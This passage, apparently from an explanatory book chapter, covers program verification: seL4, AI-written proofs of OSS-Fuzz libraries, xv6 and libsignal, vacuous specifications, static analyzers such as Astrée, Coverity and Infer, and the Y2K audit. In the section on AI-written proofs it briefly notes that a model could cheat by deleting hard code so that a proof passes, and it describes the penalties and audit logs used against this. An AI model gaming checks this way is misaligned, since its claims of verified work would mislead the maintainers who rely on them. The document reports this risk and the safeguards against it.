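Heiser calls this saving "highly optimistic", because the ten specifications together would almost certainly be longer than the original. Each must state what its module requires from the others. If each needed 200 lines, the effort would be 400,000 units and the saving would fall from 90% to 60%. At about 316 lines each, there would be no saving. The calculation also goes beyond the evidence, which concerns individual lemmas that people proved in one proof assistant.

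A minimal microkernel can't be split up much because its functions depend heavily on each other. seL4 is therefore a poor example of Parnas's principle, and its developers made it provable mainly by leaving things out. Modules are more useful in the software that runs on top. Most components of LionsOS, the operating system built on seL4, have fewer than 500 lines of code, and the kernel prevents each from accessing another's memory. Heiser reports that early attempts suggest it is feasible to verify such components separately with automated tools.

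### The objection that real specifications are untidy

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, simplify it and use the result in their own work. They thought proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone to do this, and so could never be trusted in the same way.

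They also objected that verifiers worked on the wrong kind of program. Sorting has a short, tidy specification, but a billing or ticketing system must handle special cases, tax rules and old file formats, so its specification will be about as long and untidy as the program, and about as likely to contain mistakes. They saw no reason to think a proof about a large system would be the sum of many small proofs, as the arithmetic above assumes.

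The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra dismissed an early version of the paper as "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". In his 1972 Turing Award lecture, he had argued that programmers should develop a program and its proof together, so that the proof shapes the program. This approach answers the complaint about long, dull proofs for new programs, but not for existing ones such as billing systems.

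Proof assistants have since dealt with the worry about unread proofs, because a small checker examines every step. De Millo and colleagues were wrong about what machines could check, but their point about specifications has held up well. The checker can't establish that the specification is right. seL4's abstract specification was about 4,900 lines for 8,700 lines of C, even though the kernel's designers had removed almost everything they could.

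### Earlier attempts on existing code

Microsoft's Hyper-V, which lets several operating systems share one computer, was an early test of verification on a large program not written for proof. It had about 100,000 lines of C and 5,000 of assembly. From 2007, engineers in the Verisoft XT project added preconditions and postconditions to the code, and a tool called VCC tried to prove automatically that the code met them. Gu, Shao and colleagues, who verified a kernel of their own design in 2016, report that the project covered only about a fifth of Hyper-V and did not prove full functional correctness even for that part.

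Verification succeeded on a much smaller program, an implementation of HMAC from the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. HMAC is a method of checking that nobody has altered a message. Beringer, Petcher and colleagues (2015) proved that a lightly adapted old version of the C code computes exactly what the official standard defines. They also proved that HMAC, as the standard defines it, has the security cryptographers expect. The code was only a few hundred lines long, and a precise specification already existed, which is rarely true of business software.

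### Proofs written by AI agents

A proof assistant rejects any faulty proof that a language model writes, and the model can then try again. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that this would make proofs cheap enough for ordinary software. Within a year, three projects had produced proofs about existing code on a scale that human teams had never attempted.

The largest effort was by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem, on 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs programs on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make them crash. Each library has one or more harnesses, small test programs that pass the generated input to the library's functions. Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 of these harnesses into theorems.

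In the process Lim and colleagues describe, a compiler combines the library and the harness into one binary for RISC-V, a processor design with a public formal description, and adds checks that turn memory errors into crashes. Software then generates the theorem that, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed check. Claude writes a proof in Rocq. If it finds a bug, it patches the library and proves the theorem for the patched version. Since a model could cheat by removing difficult code, the system penalizes patches and logs them all for auditing.

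Claude found hundreds of bugs in this way. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the example of a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the published material also includes specifications that Claude could not prove.

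Freedom from crashes is a much weaker property than functional correctness. Some harnesses check more, for instance that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original. OpenNET describes a separate demonstration in which Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib compression follows its published standard.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude to prove a stronger theorem about xv6, a small Unix-style kernel for teaching. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a list of error messages. The theorem holds only if the kernel correctly manages memory, switches between programs and handles interrupts while running the command. It covers the binary running on eight cores, including the boot code and assembly, which seL4's proof assumes are correct. The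 work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal description of the RISC-V processor. They verified the existing kernel, changing it only to fix bugs and make a few minor adjustments, such as disabling some debugging code for students.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a proof about libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent writes specifications under human guidance and other agents write the proofs in Lean. The agents worked on unmodified code compiled for the Arm processors found in most phones. They proved, among other things, that someone who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages, and that a conversation becomes secure again afterward. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that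 the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* adds that the proof revealed no new flaws in the parts it covered.

| Code | Outside the proof | Lines of proof | Time | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 239 test programs for 123 libraries | inputs of 64 MB or more, multithreading, libraries loaded at run time, faulty hardware | about 180 million | a few weeks | OpenNET, EconoTimes |
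| xv6 kernel | whether the system keeps making progress, leaks between programs | about 1.6 million | 102 days | Kaashoek and Zeldovich |
| libsignal test program | group chats, phone apps, key generation, leaks through timing and similar clues | about 6.5 million | — | Chaudhuri and colleagues, *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* |

seL4's correctness proof took 11 person-years, so these times are remarkably short. The AI-written proofs are also much longer. xv6 has about 240 lines of proof for every line of code, roughly ten times as many as seL4 had in 2009, though its proof covers far more detail about the hardware. And stronger theorems still seem to cost more. A typical OSS-Fuzz test program has about 18,000 instructions and 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction, while xv6 has about 183. Human labour hasn't vanished either. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned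 the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

These projects show that a program doesn't have to be designed for proof before someone can prove something useful about it. But each had something that made proof easier. xv6 is small, and Kaashoek and others wrote it for students to read. Cryptographers had already defined precisely what a protocol like Signal's should guarantee. The 123 libraries include plenty of untidy code, but the theorem proved about them is much weaker. None of these results is comparable to proving that a billing system sends the right bills.

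Some companies still change their code before verifying it. Microsoft is rewriting its encryption library SymCrypt in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. According to a slide presentation by the project behind the Lean proof assistant (Lean, 2026), its tools can verify the new code as engineers write it, without restricting them to special features. This is a lighter burden than the seL4 team accepted, but choosing Rust already removes some of the hardest problems in verifying C.

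### Does anyone understand the code better afterwards?

When people write a proof by hand, they have to work out why the program is correct. The seL4 team spent most of its effort finding invariants, and an engineer can learn a lot about the kernel from them. An AI-written proof contains invariants too, but somebody would have to find them in hundreds of thousands of lines. Rocq had checked the proofs, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to inspect them, which they consider a benefit.

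They still had to understand xv6 well enough to design the intermediate specifications. The work on the 123 libraries required less understanding, because software generated each theorem from an existing test. Maintainers gain a list of bugs, some patches and a guarantee, but they may understand their library no better than before. Nobody seems to have tested whether engineers answer questions about a program better after an AI agent has proved something about it.

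Writing the specification is more likely to teach people something than writing the proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, list what an engineer must decide before proving anything about a queue that several threads share, including whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether the program can run out of memory, and which operations happen as a single step. An engineer who leaves these decisions to a model skips the work that might have explained the program.

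### When a proved specification says too little

The faulty chunk-reading function shows how a correct proof can mislead. Its test harness opens the data, reads from it once and closes it, so `pos` is always 0, the only safe value. The theorem that the harness never crashes is therefore true, even though the function is faulty. Lim and colleagues invented the function, so it isn't evidence of how many of the 123 libraries have such a bug. They conclude that the main difficulty in verification has moved from finding proofs to deciding what to prove.

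Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) showed in *Verified but Vacuous* that a program can be labelled "verified" when little about it has been checked. They rebuilt another team's system for producing verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7, and ran it ten times on each of 164 small programming exercises. The system wrote programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, which accepted 99.1% of them. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the verifier had checked only basic properties, such as whether the program finishes. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in a separate specification.

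The other programs may still be correct. About 93% of all attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests, and a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification. The example in the original system's prompt had no postcondition, and the model may have copied its form. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report results, because a single acceptance rate does not show whether the verifier had anything important to check.

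Requiring a postcondition doesn't ensure that a verified program is correct, because the postcondition may be too weak. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, but its postcondition requires only that the result isn't negative. A function that always returns 0 satisfies this, even for the list 5, 3, 7. Vempaty and colleagues' own system accepts a program only if a postcondition refers to the specification. On two sets of exercises, 11% and 15% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications may explain some of these failures, but so may faulty tests or errors in translating the programs, and the results don't show which cause is most common. Even among 1,316 verified programs that passed the tests for one set, only 41% also passed a stricter check, which included whether their postconditions rejected wrong answers.

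A theorem can also be empty because its conditions are impossible. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI system that had to translate into Lean the deliberately false step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system declared x to be a whole number. No whole number makes 3^x equal to 5, so the condition is never true and any conclusion follows from it, including the false one. In Hoare's terms, a program with an impossible precondition satisfies any postcondition.

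People also write formal rules that have no effect. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examined 113 formal clauses, each meant to deny certain requests for access to data, and found that 12 of them covered no requests. One restricted "registered private receivers" of documents, but all 16 private receivers in the system were unregistered. Three people had independently translated that rule into a formal clause, and all three clauses were faithful to the rule but denied no requests.

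Software can catch some of these failures. The access-control study added a check that every clause applies to at least one request. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes testing a theorem by replacing its conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checking whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, and the theorem's conditions probably contradict each other. The researchers added the test after finding contradictory conditions in a theorem that had passed an earlier check for faithfulness.

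A specification that describes the wrong program is harder to detect. Tolmach and Klaus describe how researchers asked Claude to model the way Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned roughly the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Such specifications written by leading models scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the real program. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need for expertise, but these figures come from other researchers.

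Lim and colleagues propose replacing fuzzing harnesses with ones that cover every legal use of a library. For the chunk reader, a harness would turn its input into any sequence of open, read and close calls, and reject only sequences that break the rules, such as reading before opening. The second read would then expose the bug. AI agents work out the rules from the code and documentation, and people check the result. Lim and colleagues have released harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge, because proving something about arbitrary sequences of calls is much harder than proving it about one. A library with a small, clear interface has fewer rules to find and check, so information hiding remains useful even when AI writes the proof.

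## Can one property be checked across millions of lines of code?

Engineers can check a property that every program should have without writing a separate specification for each one. For example, no C program should divide by zero or write past the end of an array. Static analysis derives facts about a program from its code without running it. Companies use it to look for these errors in codebases of up to 100 million lines, about 10,000 times the size of the seL4 kernel.

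### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no program can decide correctly, for every program it examines, whether that program's behaviour has a particular property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which all programs have or none do. Møller and Schwartzbach (2025), in *Static Program Analysis*, illustrate the reasoning with a variable that may or may not keep its value. Suppose an analyser could always tell whether `x` stays at 17, and someone gave it this code, in which `P` is any program that doesn't touch `x`:

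```
x = 17;
run(P);
x = 18;
```

If `P` finishes, `x` becomes 18, and if `P` runs forever, `x` stays at 17. The analyser could therefore tell whether any program finishes, but Alan Turing had already proved that no program can do that in every case.

Even a short program can be extremely hard to analyse. Møller and Schwartzbach give the example of one that reads three whole numbers and reports whether their cubes add up to 42. Mathematicians asked in 1954 whether such numbers exist, and found some only in 2019, after more than a million hours of computing.

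But Rice's theorem doesn't prevent an analyser from giving correct answers about most of the programs people write, provided it can sometimes return "maybe". Designers try to make "maybe" rare, because an analyser that always returned it would never be wrong but would be useless. A sound analysis reports every "maybe" as an alarm. It never misses a violation of the property it checks, though some of its alarms may be false, meaning that the error can't happen. If it raises no alarms, it has proved that the program has the property.

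### A loop, step by step

Many sound analysers use abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s. The analyser works through the program using approximations that cover all possible values, instead of running it on particular ones. The simplest approximation is an interval, which gives the lowest and highest values a variable might have. The following code averages ten scores, stored in positions 0 to 9 of a list:

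```
i = 0;  n = 0;  sum = 0;
while (i < 10) {
    sum = sum + score[i];
    i = i + 1;
    n = n + 1;
}
average = sum / n;
```

The analyser must check that `score[i]` is always inside the list and that `n` is never zero when the program divides by it. To keep the example short, we assume whole numbers can grow without limit.

When the program first reaches the loop, `i` and `n` are both 0. After one round they are both 1, so the analyser extends their intervals to [0, 1], then to [0, 2], and so on. The loop's condition stops the interval for `i` from growing past [0, 10]. But no condition involves `n`, so its interval would keep growing and the analysis would never finish.

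Widening solves this problem by replacing a bound that keeps growing with a much larger one, in this case infinity. The analyser then confirms that another round produces no value outside the new intervals. These intervals are usually wider than necessary, so the analyser works through the loop once more from them, a step called narrowing. The condition `i < 10` limits `i` to [0, 9] inside the loop, and adding 1 gives [1, 10]. Including the starting value of 0 extends the interval to [0, 10]. For `n`, the same calculation gives [0, ∞] again.

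| Values at the top of the loop | `i` | `n` |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| After one round | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| After widening | [0, ∞] | [0, ∞] |
| After narrowing | [0, 10] | [0, ∞] |

The analyser has now proved that the code never reads outside the list, because `i` is between 0 and 9 whenever the program reads a score. It found the invariant it needed by itself, whereas the seL4 team worked out its invariants by hand. But the interval for `n` includes 0, so the analyser warns of a possible division by zero. This is a false alarm, since `n` always equals `i`, which is 10 when the loop ends. The analyser misses this because intervals describe each variable separately and can't record that two variables are equal.

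A more detailed approximation, called an octagon, also records limits on the sums and differences of pairs of variables. Because `n - i` is always 0, the analyser can calculate that `n` is 10 after the loop, and it no longer raises the alarm. However, octagons require a lot of computation, because a program with 10,000 variables has about 50 million pairs.

### Airbus flight-control software

Researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began building a sound analyser called Astrée in 2001. It looks for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading outside a list, or calculating a number too large for its type. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) explains that they developed it on a program that had run for ten years without such an error, so they could assume that the alarms were false. They traced alarms back to their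 causes and made the analysis more precise, and a single improvement often removed dozens of alarms or more. For a program of 132,000 lines, they reduced the number of alarms from 1,200 to 11. To limit the computation needed, they used octagons only for small groups of variables that the program combines in its calculations.

In November 2003 Astrée proved that the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software, 132,000 lines of C, had no run-time errors. According to the École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the analysis took 80 minutes on a PC and raised no false alarms. Airbus also used Astrée on the A380's control software before the plane first flew in 2005.

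In *Astrée*, two Airbus engineers, Delmas and Souyris, describe applying the tool of the same name to another control program, which had about 200,000 lines after preprocessing. Each run took about six hours, and the first produced 467 alarms. Many came from one frequently used piece of code, for which the tool was widening too often. Its developers added an option to widen less often, which left 327 alarms. The engineers then told the tool to analyse part of an interpolation function separately for each position in a table, which left 11.

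At least one of the 11 alarms was genuine. The program checked that two hardware readings were large enough before dividing by their sum, but the hardware could change the readings after the check. The engineers eventually reduced the alarms to zero.

They had to investigate every alarm, because a genuine one can hide others. If `x` may be 0 and the program calculates `1/x` on two successive lines, Astrée warns only about the first. It assumes that a run stops at an error, so any run that reaches the second line must have a non-zero `x`. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that even a 5% rate of false alarms would take several person-years to investigate in a program of a few hundred thousand lines.

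Airbus did not have to change how it produced its software, but that software was unusually easy to analyse. A program had generated most of the code from control engineers' diagrams. The code ran as one large loop that read the sensors, calculated the outputs and waited for the next clock tick. It never requested extra memory while running, no function called itself, and it used pointers in only one simple way. The engineers also supplied the range of each input and, because flight time is limited, a maximum number of times the main loop could repeat.

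The researchers later tried to extend the method to avionics software in which several tasks run at once. After four years, a version called AstréeA could analyse a program of 1.6 million lines, though it raised many alarms, according to *INS*, a document from the French research agency ANR.

### Giving up soundness to find bugs

Coverity, a company that began selling a university research tool in 2002, instead looks for as many serious bugs as its analyser can find, without trying to prove that none remain. The analyser can skip assembly code, difficult functions or entire files. By December 2009, about 700 customers were using it on more than a billion lines of code in total (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010, *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*).

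Most customers ran the tool overnight, so it had to analyse at least 1,400 lines a minute. Its reports also had to convince programmers who had never seen it before. In one recurring argument, the tool warned that a program was writing to the fifth position of a list with only four. A programmer replied, "No, ANSI lets you write 1 past the end of the array." (ANSI published the C standard, which allows no such thing.)

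Bessey and colleagues found that programmers often dismissed a correct warning as false if they couldn't understand it. When more than about 30% of the warnings were false, people started to ignore the tool and missed real bugs among the false alarms. The first few warnings mattered most. Coverity therefore aimed to keep false alarms below 20%, and usually accepted missing some bugs to do so. For years the company left out checks for errors between tasks running at the same time because these errors, though fairly easy to find, were hard to explain to many users.

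Missed bugs attract much less attention than false alarms because nobody sees the warnings a tool fails to give. A mistake in the original research tool made it ignore most uses of lists for more than nine months. Finding more bugs could also annoy customers. One company had fixed about 1,200 of the 2,400 errors the tool reported, then installed a new version that reported 3,600. The manager was furious that his team's progress seemed to have vanished.

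Reducing false alarms usually means missing more bugs, and the right balance depends on how much harm a missed bug would do and who reads the warnings. Astrée's users are willing to spend months investigating warnings because they need a proof. A company checking a shopping website may reasonably prefer a short list of likely bugs.

### Checking each change at Facebook

Facebook's analyser Infer works out a summary of what each procedure requires and delivers, much like the preconditions and postconditions described earlier, but without anyone having to write them. When it analyses a call to a procedure, it uses the summary instead of reading the procedure's code again. After a programmer changes something, Infer therefore needs to analyse only the affected procedures instead of the whole codebase. This analysis takes about 15 minutes on average.

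The summaries also let Infer find errors that involve many procedures. In OpenSSL, it found a function that could return a null pointer (an address that refers to nothing) to code that then tried to use it. The null value came from several calls deeper in the program, and Infer's explanation of the bug had 61 steps. OpenSSL's developers fixed this bug and 14 others that Infer's team reported.

The timing of a warning mattered at least as much as its accuracy. Facebook first ran Infer every night on its whole Android codebase. The team chose 20 to 30 reports and assigned each to the programmer who seemed best able to fix the problem. Almost none of the programmers fixed theirs, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false. When Infer later commented on new changes during code review, programmers fixed more than 70% of the problems it reported. An earlier account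 by Facebook gives a rate of around 80%.

Programmers explained that during a review they were already thinking about the code, and the warning was clearly relevant. To fix an old bug, they had to interrupt other work, and the code's author might have left the company. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, and new code is probably easier to change than old code, but the difference is too large to ignore. Many of Coverity's customers had independently adopted a similar policy of recording old bugs and fixing only new ones.

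A fix rate doesn't show how many bugs a tool misses. Facebook also built Zoncolan, which traces data from untrusted users to places where it could do harm. It can check 100 million lines in under 30 minutes. By 2019 Zoncolan was finding 43% of the company's severe security bugs. Facebook knew of about 11 bugs that Zoncolan should have caught but had missed, a count that excludes any missed bugs not yet discovered.

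### Language models as alarm filters

Many tools still produce far more false alarms than Coverity would have accepted. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, cite false-alarm rates above 95% when leading open-source tools look for null-pointer errors in large projects such as Linux. They also studied 433 alarms from the advertising software of Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Tencent's programmers had judged 328 of them false. At 10 to 20 minutes each, those false alarms would take 55 to 109 hours to review.

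The best method in the study combined a language model with static analysis, which gave the model the conditions under which the program could reach the suspected error. This method removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, depending on the model, while keeping most of the real bugs. Checking an alarm cost at most 12 cents with any of the methods. The models performed worse when the relevant code was long or the conditions depended on each other in complicated ways.

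Other tests of such filters are less informative than they look. *ZeroFalse* (2025) reports a test on a benchmark with 1,449 real problems and 525 false alarms, so a filter that kept every warning would have been right about 73% of the time. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) points out this imbalance and describes the opposite weakness in a test of another filter on real C and C++ projects. Experts checked 50 warnings, found that 43 were false and couldn't decide about the other seven. The filter correctly rejected 37 of the 43, but the sample contained no confirmed bugs, so the test couldn't show whether the filter would have discarded real ones.

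A filter that occasionally discards a warning about a real bug may still help a company that would otherwise ignore most warnings. But it would invalidate a proof like the one for the A340, because even one wrongly discarded alarm could point to an error the analysis was meant to rule out. A language model could help more safely by suggesting where Astrée should analyse cases separately, as the Airbus engineers did. A bad suggestion would waste time or leave a false alarm in place, but it couldn't hide an error, because Astrée would still cover every case.

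### What a result without alarms guarantees

When Astrée raises no alarms, the program has no run-time errors on any run that fits the engineers' assumptions about its inputs and running time. This result can also help show that other guarantees apply. CompCert's theorem, for example, covers only C source programs with no undefined behavior, and Astrée can rule out many kinds of it.

But a program with no run-time errors can still do the wrong thing. Flight-control software could move the rudder the wrong way without breaking any rule of C, and a program that stores years as two digits could mistake 2000 for 1900 without causing an alarm. Souyris and Delmas write in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that proving a program has no run-time errors is "obviously not a proof that this program is safe". Airbus separately checks that its programs finish each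 calculation in time, don't run out of memory, and keep rounding errors small. Engineers can also add their own conditions for Astrée to check.

The analysis does little to explain how a program works. For the 132,000-line program, Astrée's invariant for the main loop filled a 4.5-megabyte text file with more than 80,000 statements, such as the range of one variable or the difference between two. The Airbus engineers found the ranges useful for tracing an alarm to its source, but nobody could learn the program's purpose from them.

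## What happened when a whole society checked its software for one fault?

In the late 1990s, companies and governments checked a large share of the world's software to see whether it would still handle dates correctly after 31 December 1999. They mostly left everything else in the programs alone. The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, therefore shows what it costs to look for one known fault in software of every age and kind. The work probably cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and people still disagree about how much of it was necessary.

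### Why 2000 minus 1995 came to −95

Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year. According to Columbia Engineering's *Y2K oral history*, the habit came from punched cards, which held 80 characters each, and many early databases copied the cards. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) quotes Alan Greenspan, head of the US central bank in 2000, who had been proud of saving this space in programs he wrote in the 1960s and 1970s. It had not occurred to him that anyone would use them for more than a few years.

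A program of this kind works out a person's age by subtracting one two-digit year from another:

```
                      four digits           two digits
born 1995, in 1999    1999 - 1995 = 4       99 - 95 = 4
born 1995, in 2000    2000 - 1995 = 5       00 - 95 = -95
born 1888, in 1992    1992 - 1888 = 104     92 - 88 = 4
```

Subtracting two-digit years gives the right age only if both years are in the same century. In January 2000, payroll software at Berlin's German Opera treated children born in 1995 as 95 years old, presumably because it dropped the minus sign, and denied their parents a family subsidy. The last line of the table is also a real case, that of Mary Bandar, who was invited to join a class for four-year-olds in 1992, when she was 104.

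Date comparisons also failed. An automated radio station in New Zealand kept repeating the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve 1999 because its software ranked 99 above 00 and so treated that bulletin as the latest.

### Two ways to repair a date

The more thorough repair, called expansion, was to write every year with four digits in programs, files and databases. It made the arithmetic correct for the next 8,000 years. But an organization had to convert all its stored data, test everything that used the data, and coordinate the change with everyone who exchanged files with it.

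Windowing was cheaper. Programmers left the data alone and added a rule that worked out the century whenever the program used a date. The rule depends on a pivot year, which is 20 in this example:

```
if (yy < 20)  year = 2000 + yy;   /* 00 to 19 become 2000 to 2019 */
else          year = 1900 + yy;   /* 20 to 99 become 1920 to 1999 */
```

In 2000, the program now correctly calculates the age of the child born in 1995 as 2000 − 1995 = 5. But in 2020, it turns 20 into 1920 and calculates her age as −75 instead of 25. A window also covers only 100 years, so this one would not have helped Mary Bandar. Thomas adds that programmers could easily miss a place that needed the rule, and that connected companies had to agree on a pivot. If one company chose 20 and another chose 50, a loan due in 35 would fall due in 1935 at the first and in 2035 at the second.

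Some organizations just set their computers' clocks back. Most repairs outside the United States were temporary fixes like this, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem.

Both proper repairs took a lot of work because programmers had scattered date calculations throughout their code. Thomas cites the computer scientist Peter Neumann, who observed that techniques such as information hiding, which David Parnas proposed in 1972, could have made the date format easy to change.

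### How organizations carried out the audit

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the US government for Congress, advised federal agencies in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997) to begin by making senior managers aware of the problem and appointing someone to run the programme. An agency then had to list all its systems and record what each was for, which others it exchanged data with, and whether its source code still existed. Because it might not have the time or staff to repair them all, it next ranked the systems, putting those that paid benefits or collected taxes first.

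Programmers next searched the source code for dates, increasingly with tools that performed simple static analysis. In 1996 repairs were expected to cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and forecasters thought a shortage of programmers would push the cost above $4 by 1998. Thomas says the cost fell to a few pennies instead because the tools became so good. The proof of the seL4 kernel cost hundreds of dollars per line, though it established far more.

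GAO expected testing to take over a year and more than half of the budget. Repairs introduced new mistakes, and a repaired program could still fail when it received data from an unrepaired one. The basic test was simply to set a system's clock to just before midnight on 31 December 1999 and watch what happened. When Chrysler tried this at a car plant in 1997, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. At a Swedish nuclear plant, the computers shut down the reactor. At London's Millennium Dome, so many errors appeared that they scrolled off the screen before anyone could read them.

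GAO also suggested that agencies have someone independent check the work. Private companies had a stronger incentive, because by 1997 most audit firms had warned clients that they would not approve the accounts without assurances about every critical system.

### Missing source code and buried chips

Many organizations no longer had the source code for the programs they were running. Thomas asked 60 IT directors from one large British group whether they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors, and none was confident they could. Programmers had kept corrected versions in their own directories, without documentation, and then left the company.

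Embedded chips, the small computers inside other machines, caused more alarm. One oil company had over 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms, and engineers had to replace the hardware if the fault was there. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail. By the end of 1999, test results had reduced the forecast by a factor of at least 2,000, to 0.001%. One reason, the New York Review of Books explained at the time, was that many chips measure how long a machine has been running and don't track the calendar date. The food company Kraft had to test 832 industrial controllers to learn that only about 83 used dates and that about three of those, or 4%, had a fault.

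However, engineers had the unusual advantage of knowing exactly what the fault was before they started looking, and they could provoke it by changing a clock. The deadline was fixed, so managers funded the work. Someone searching a program for unknown vulnerabilities has none of these advantages.

Organizations also learned about their own software from the audit. The Senate committee heard that many had no accurate list of their systems until they had to make one, and some documented old programs for the first time. But a programmer could repair the dates in a payroll system without learning why it calculated overtime the way it did.

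### What it cost

The US government's estimate of Year 2000 costs for its own systems rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $8.7 billion by mid-1999, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*. Organizations never agreed on how to count these costs, and the final estimates the Senate committee collected vary widely.

| Spending by | Estimate | Estimated by |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $8.34 billion | Office of Management and Budget |
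| United States, public and private | $100 billion | Department of Commerce |
| United States, public and private | $134 billion | International Data Corporation (IDC) |
| United States, public and private | $150–225 billion | Gartner Group |
| World | $320 billion | IDC |
| World | $500 billion | a *Newsweek* journalist |

Some of this money bought new computers that organizations would have needed soon anyway.

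### January 2000

Hundreds of faults appeared in January 2000, and organizations corrected most of them quickly. About 800 slot machines shut down in Delaware, and $50 million in Medicare payments arrived a day late. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250, or $2.50 a day for 100 years. One of the worst failures came from a faulty repair, which left the Pentagon unable to process data from intelligence satellites for two and a half hours. It received only a small amount of data for several days afterwards.

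A more harmful fault produced no error message. Nine British hospitals used a program called PathLAN to help assess the risk of Down's syndrome in pregnancy. The risk rises with the mother's age, and from January 2000 the program calculated dates of birth incorrectly. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The fault was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

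The number of failures will probably never be known. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had officially reported no incidents even though reliable news services had described some. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems (Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). Other accounts may exaggerate. Thomas repeats a report of 15 reactor shutdowns in four countries, including the United States, but the committee recorded only minor faults there, in non-safety systems at seven nuclear plants.

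### Was the effort necessary?

The Australian economist Quiggin (2005) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. Quiggin points to Italy, where the official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999 and organizations repaired only critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid the country around New Year. Yet Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did Australia, which had spent an estimated A$12 billion. Small businesses that had done nothing also had few problems. Quiggin concludes that most organizations should have waited and fixed faults as they appeared, except in a few systems that could not be allowed to stop.

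He thinks this was clear by mid-1999. Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as programs began to calculate with later dates, so about twice as many should have followed in 2000. Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so by this reasoning none should have been expected in 2000. But by 1999 organizations had already repaired many of the systems that might have failed, which weakens the argument.

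Quiggin's explanation for the spending is more convincing. A manager who recommended waiting would get little credit for the savings and all the blame for a failure, whereas one who recommended a full audit could attribute a January without failures to the audit.

Defenders of the effort reply that Italy did more than it seemed to. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) says that large companies there acted even though the government was less active in public. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations had helped to set up, divided each country's 1999 spending by its number of telephone lines, a rough measure of how much technology it had. The United States spent about $195 per line, Italy half that ($97) and Venezuela $38. Late starters also had better tools and could use products that suppliers had already corrected. Quiggin asks why, in that case, Australia didn't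 wait too. It probably could have, although some countries had to start early and pay for the first tools.

IDC estimated that $70 billion worldwide, or about a fifth of its total, was wasted because of hype. Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that Basil Logan, chairman of New Zealand's readiness commission, rejected the estimate because IDC had based it on countries such as Russia and Vietnam, which depended less on technology.

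Nobody can settle the dispute, because no country left a comparable set of systems unrepaired as an experiment. Many of those who argue about it have a reputation at stake. Thomas led the Y2K work at the consultancy Deloitte, and Quiggin had publicly dismissed the danger in 1999. But testing did find faults that it would have been reckless to leave until they caused a failure. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired, and BP's exploration business said that one error on its oil platforms justified its entire programme. Repairing critical systems was probably worth the money. Much of the work on chips and small businesses probably wasn't, though engineers learned this about the chips only by testing them.

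### The pivot year arrives

Faults that engineers missed in the 1990s still turn up occasionally. In *The Y2K Bug In BSD 2.11 That Survived 2000*, Posch (2026) describes one that apparently went unnoticed in an old version of Unix until this year.

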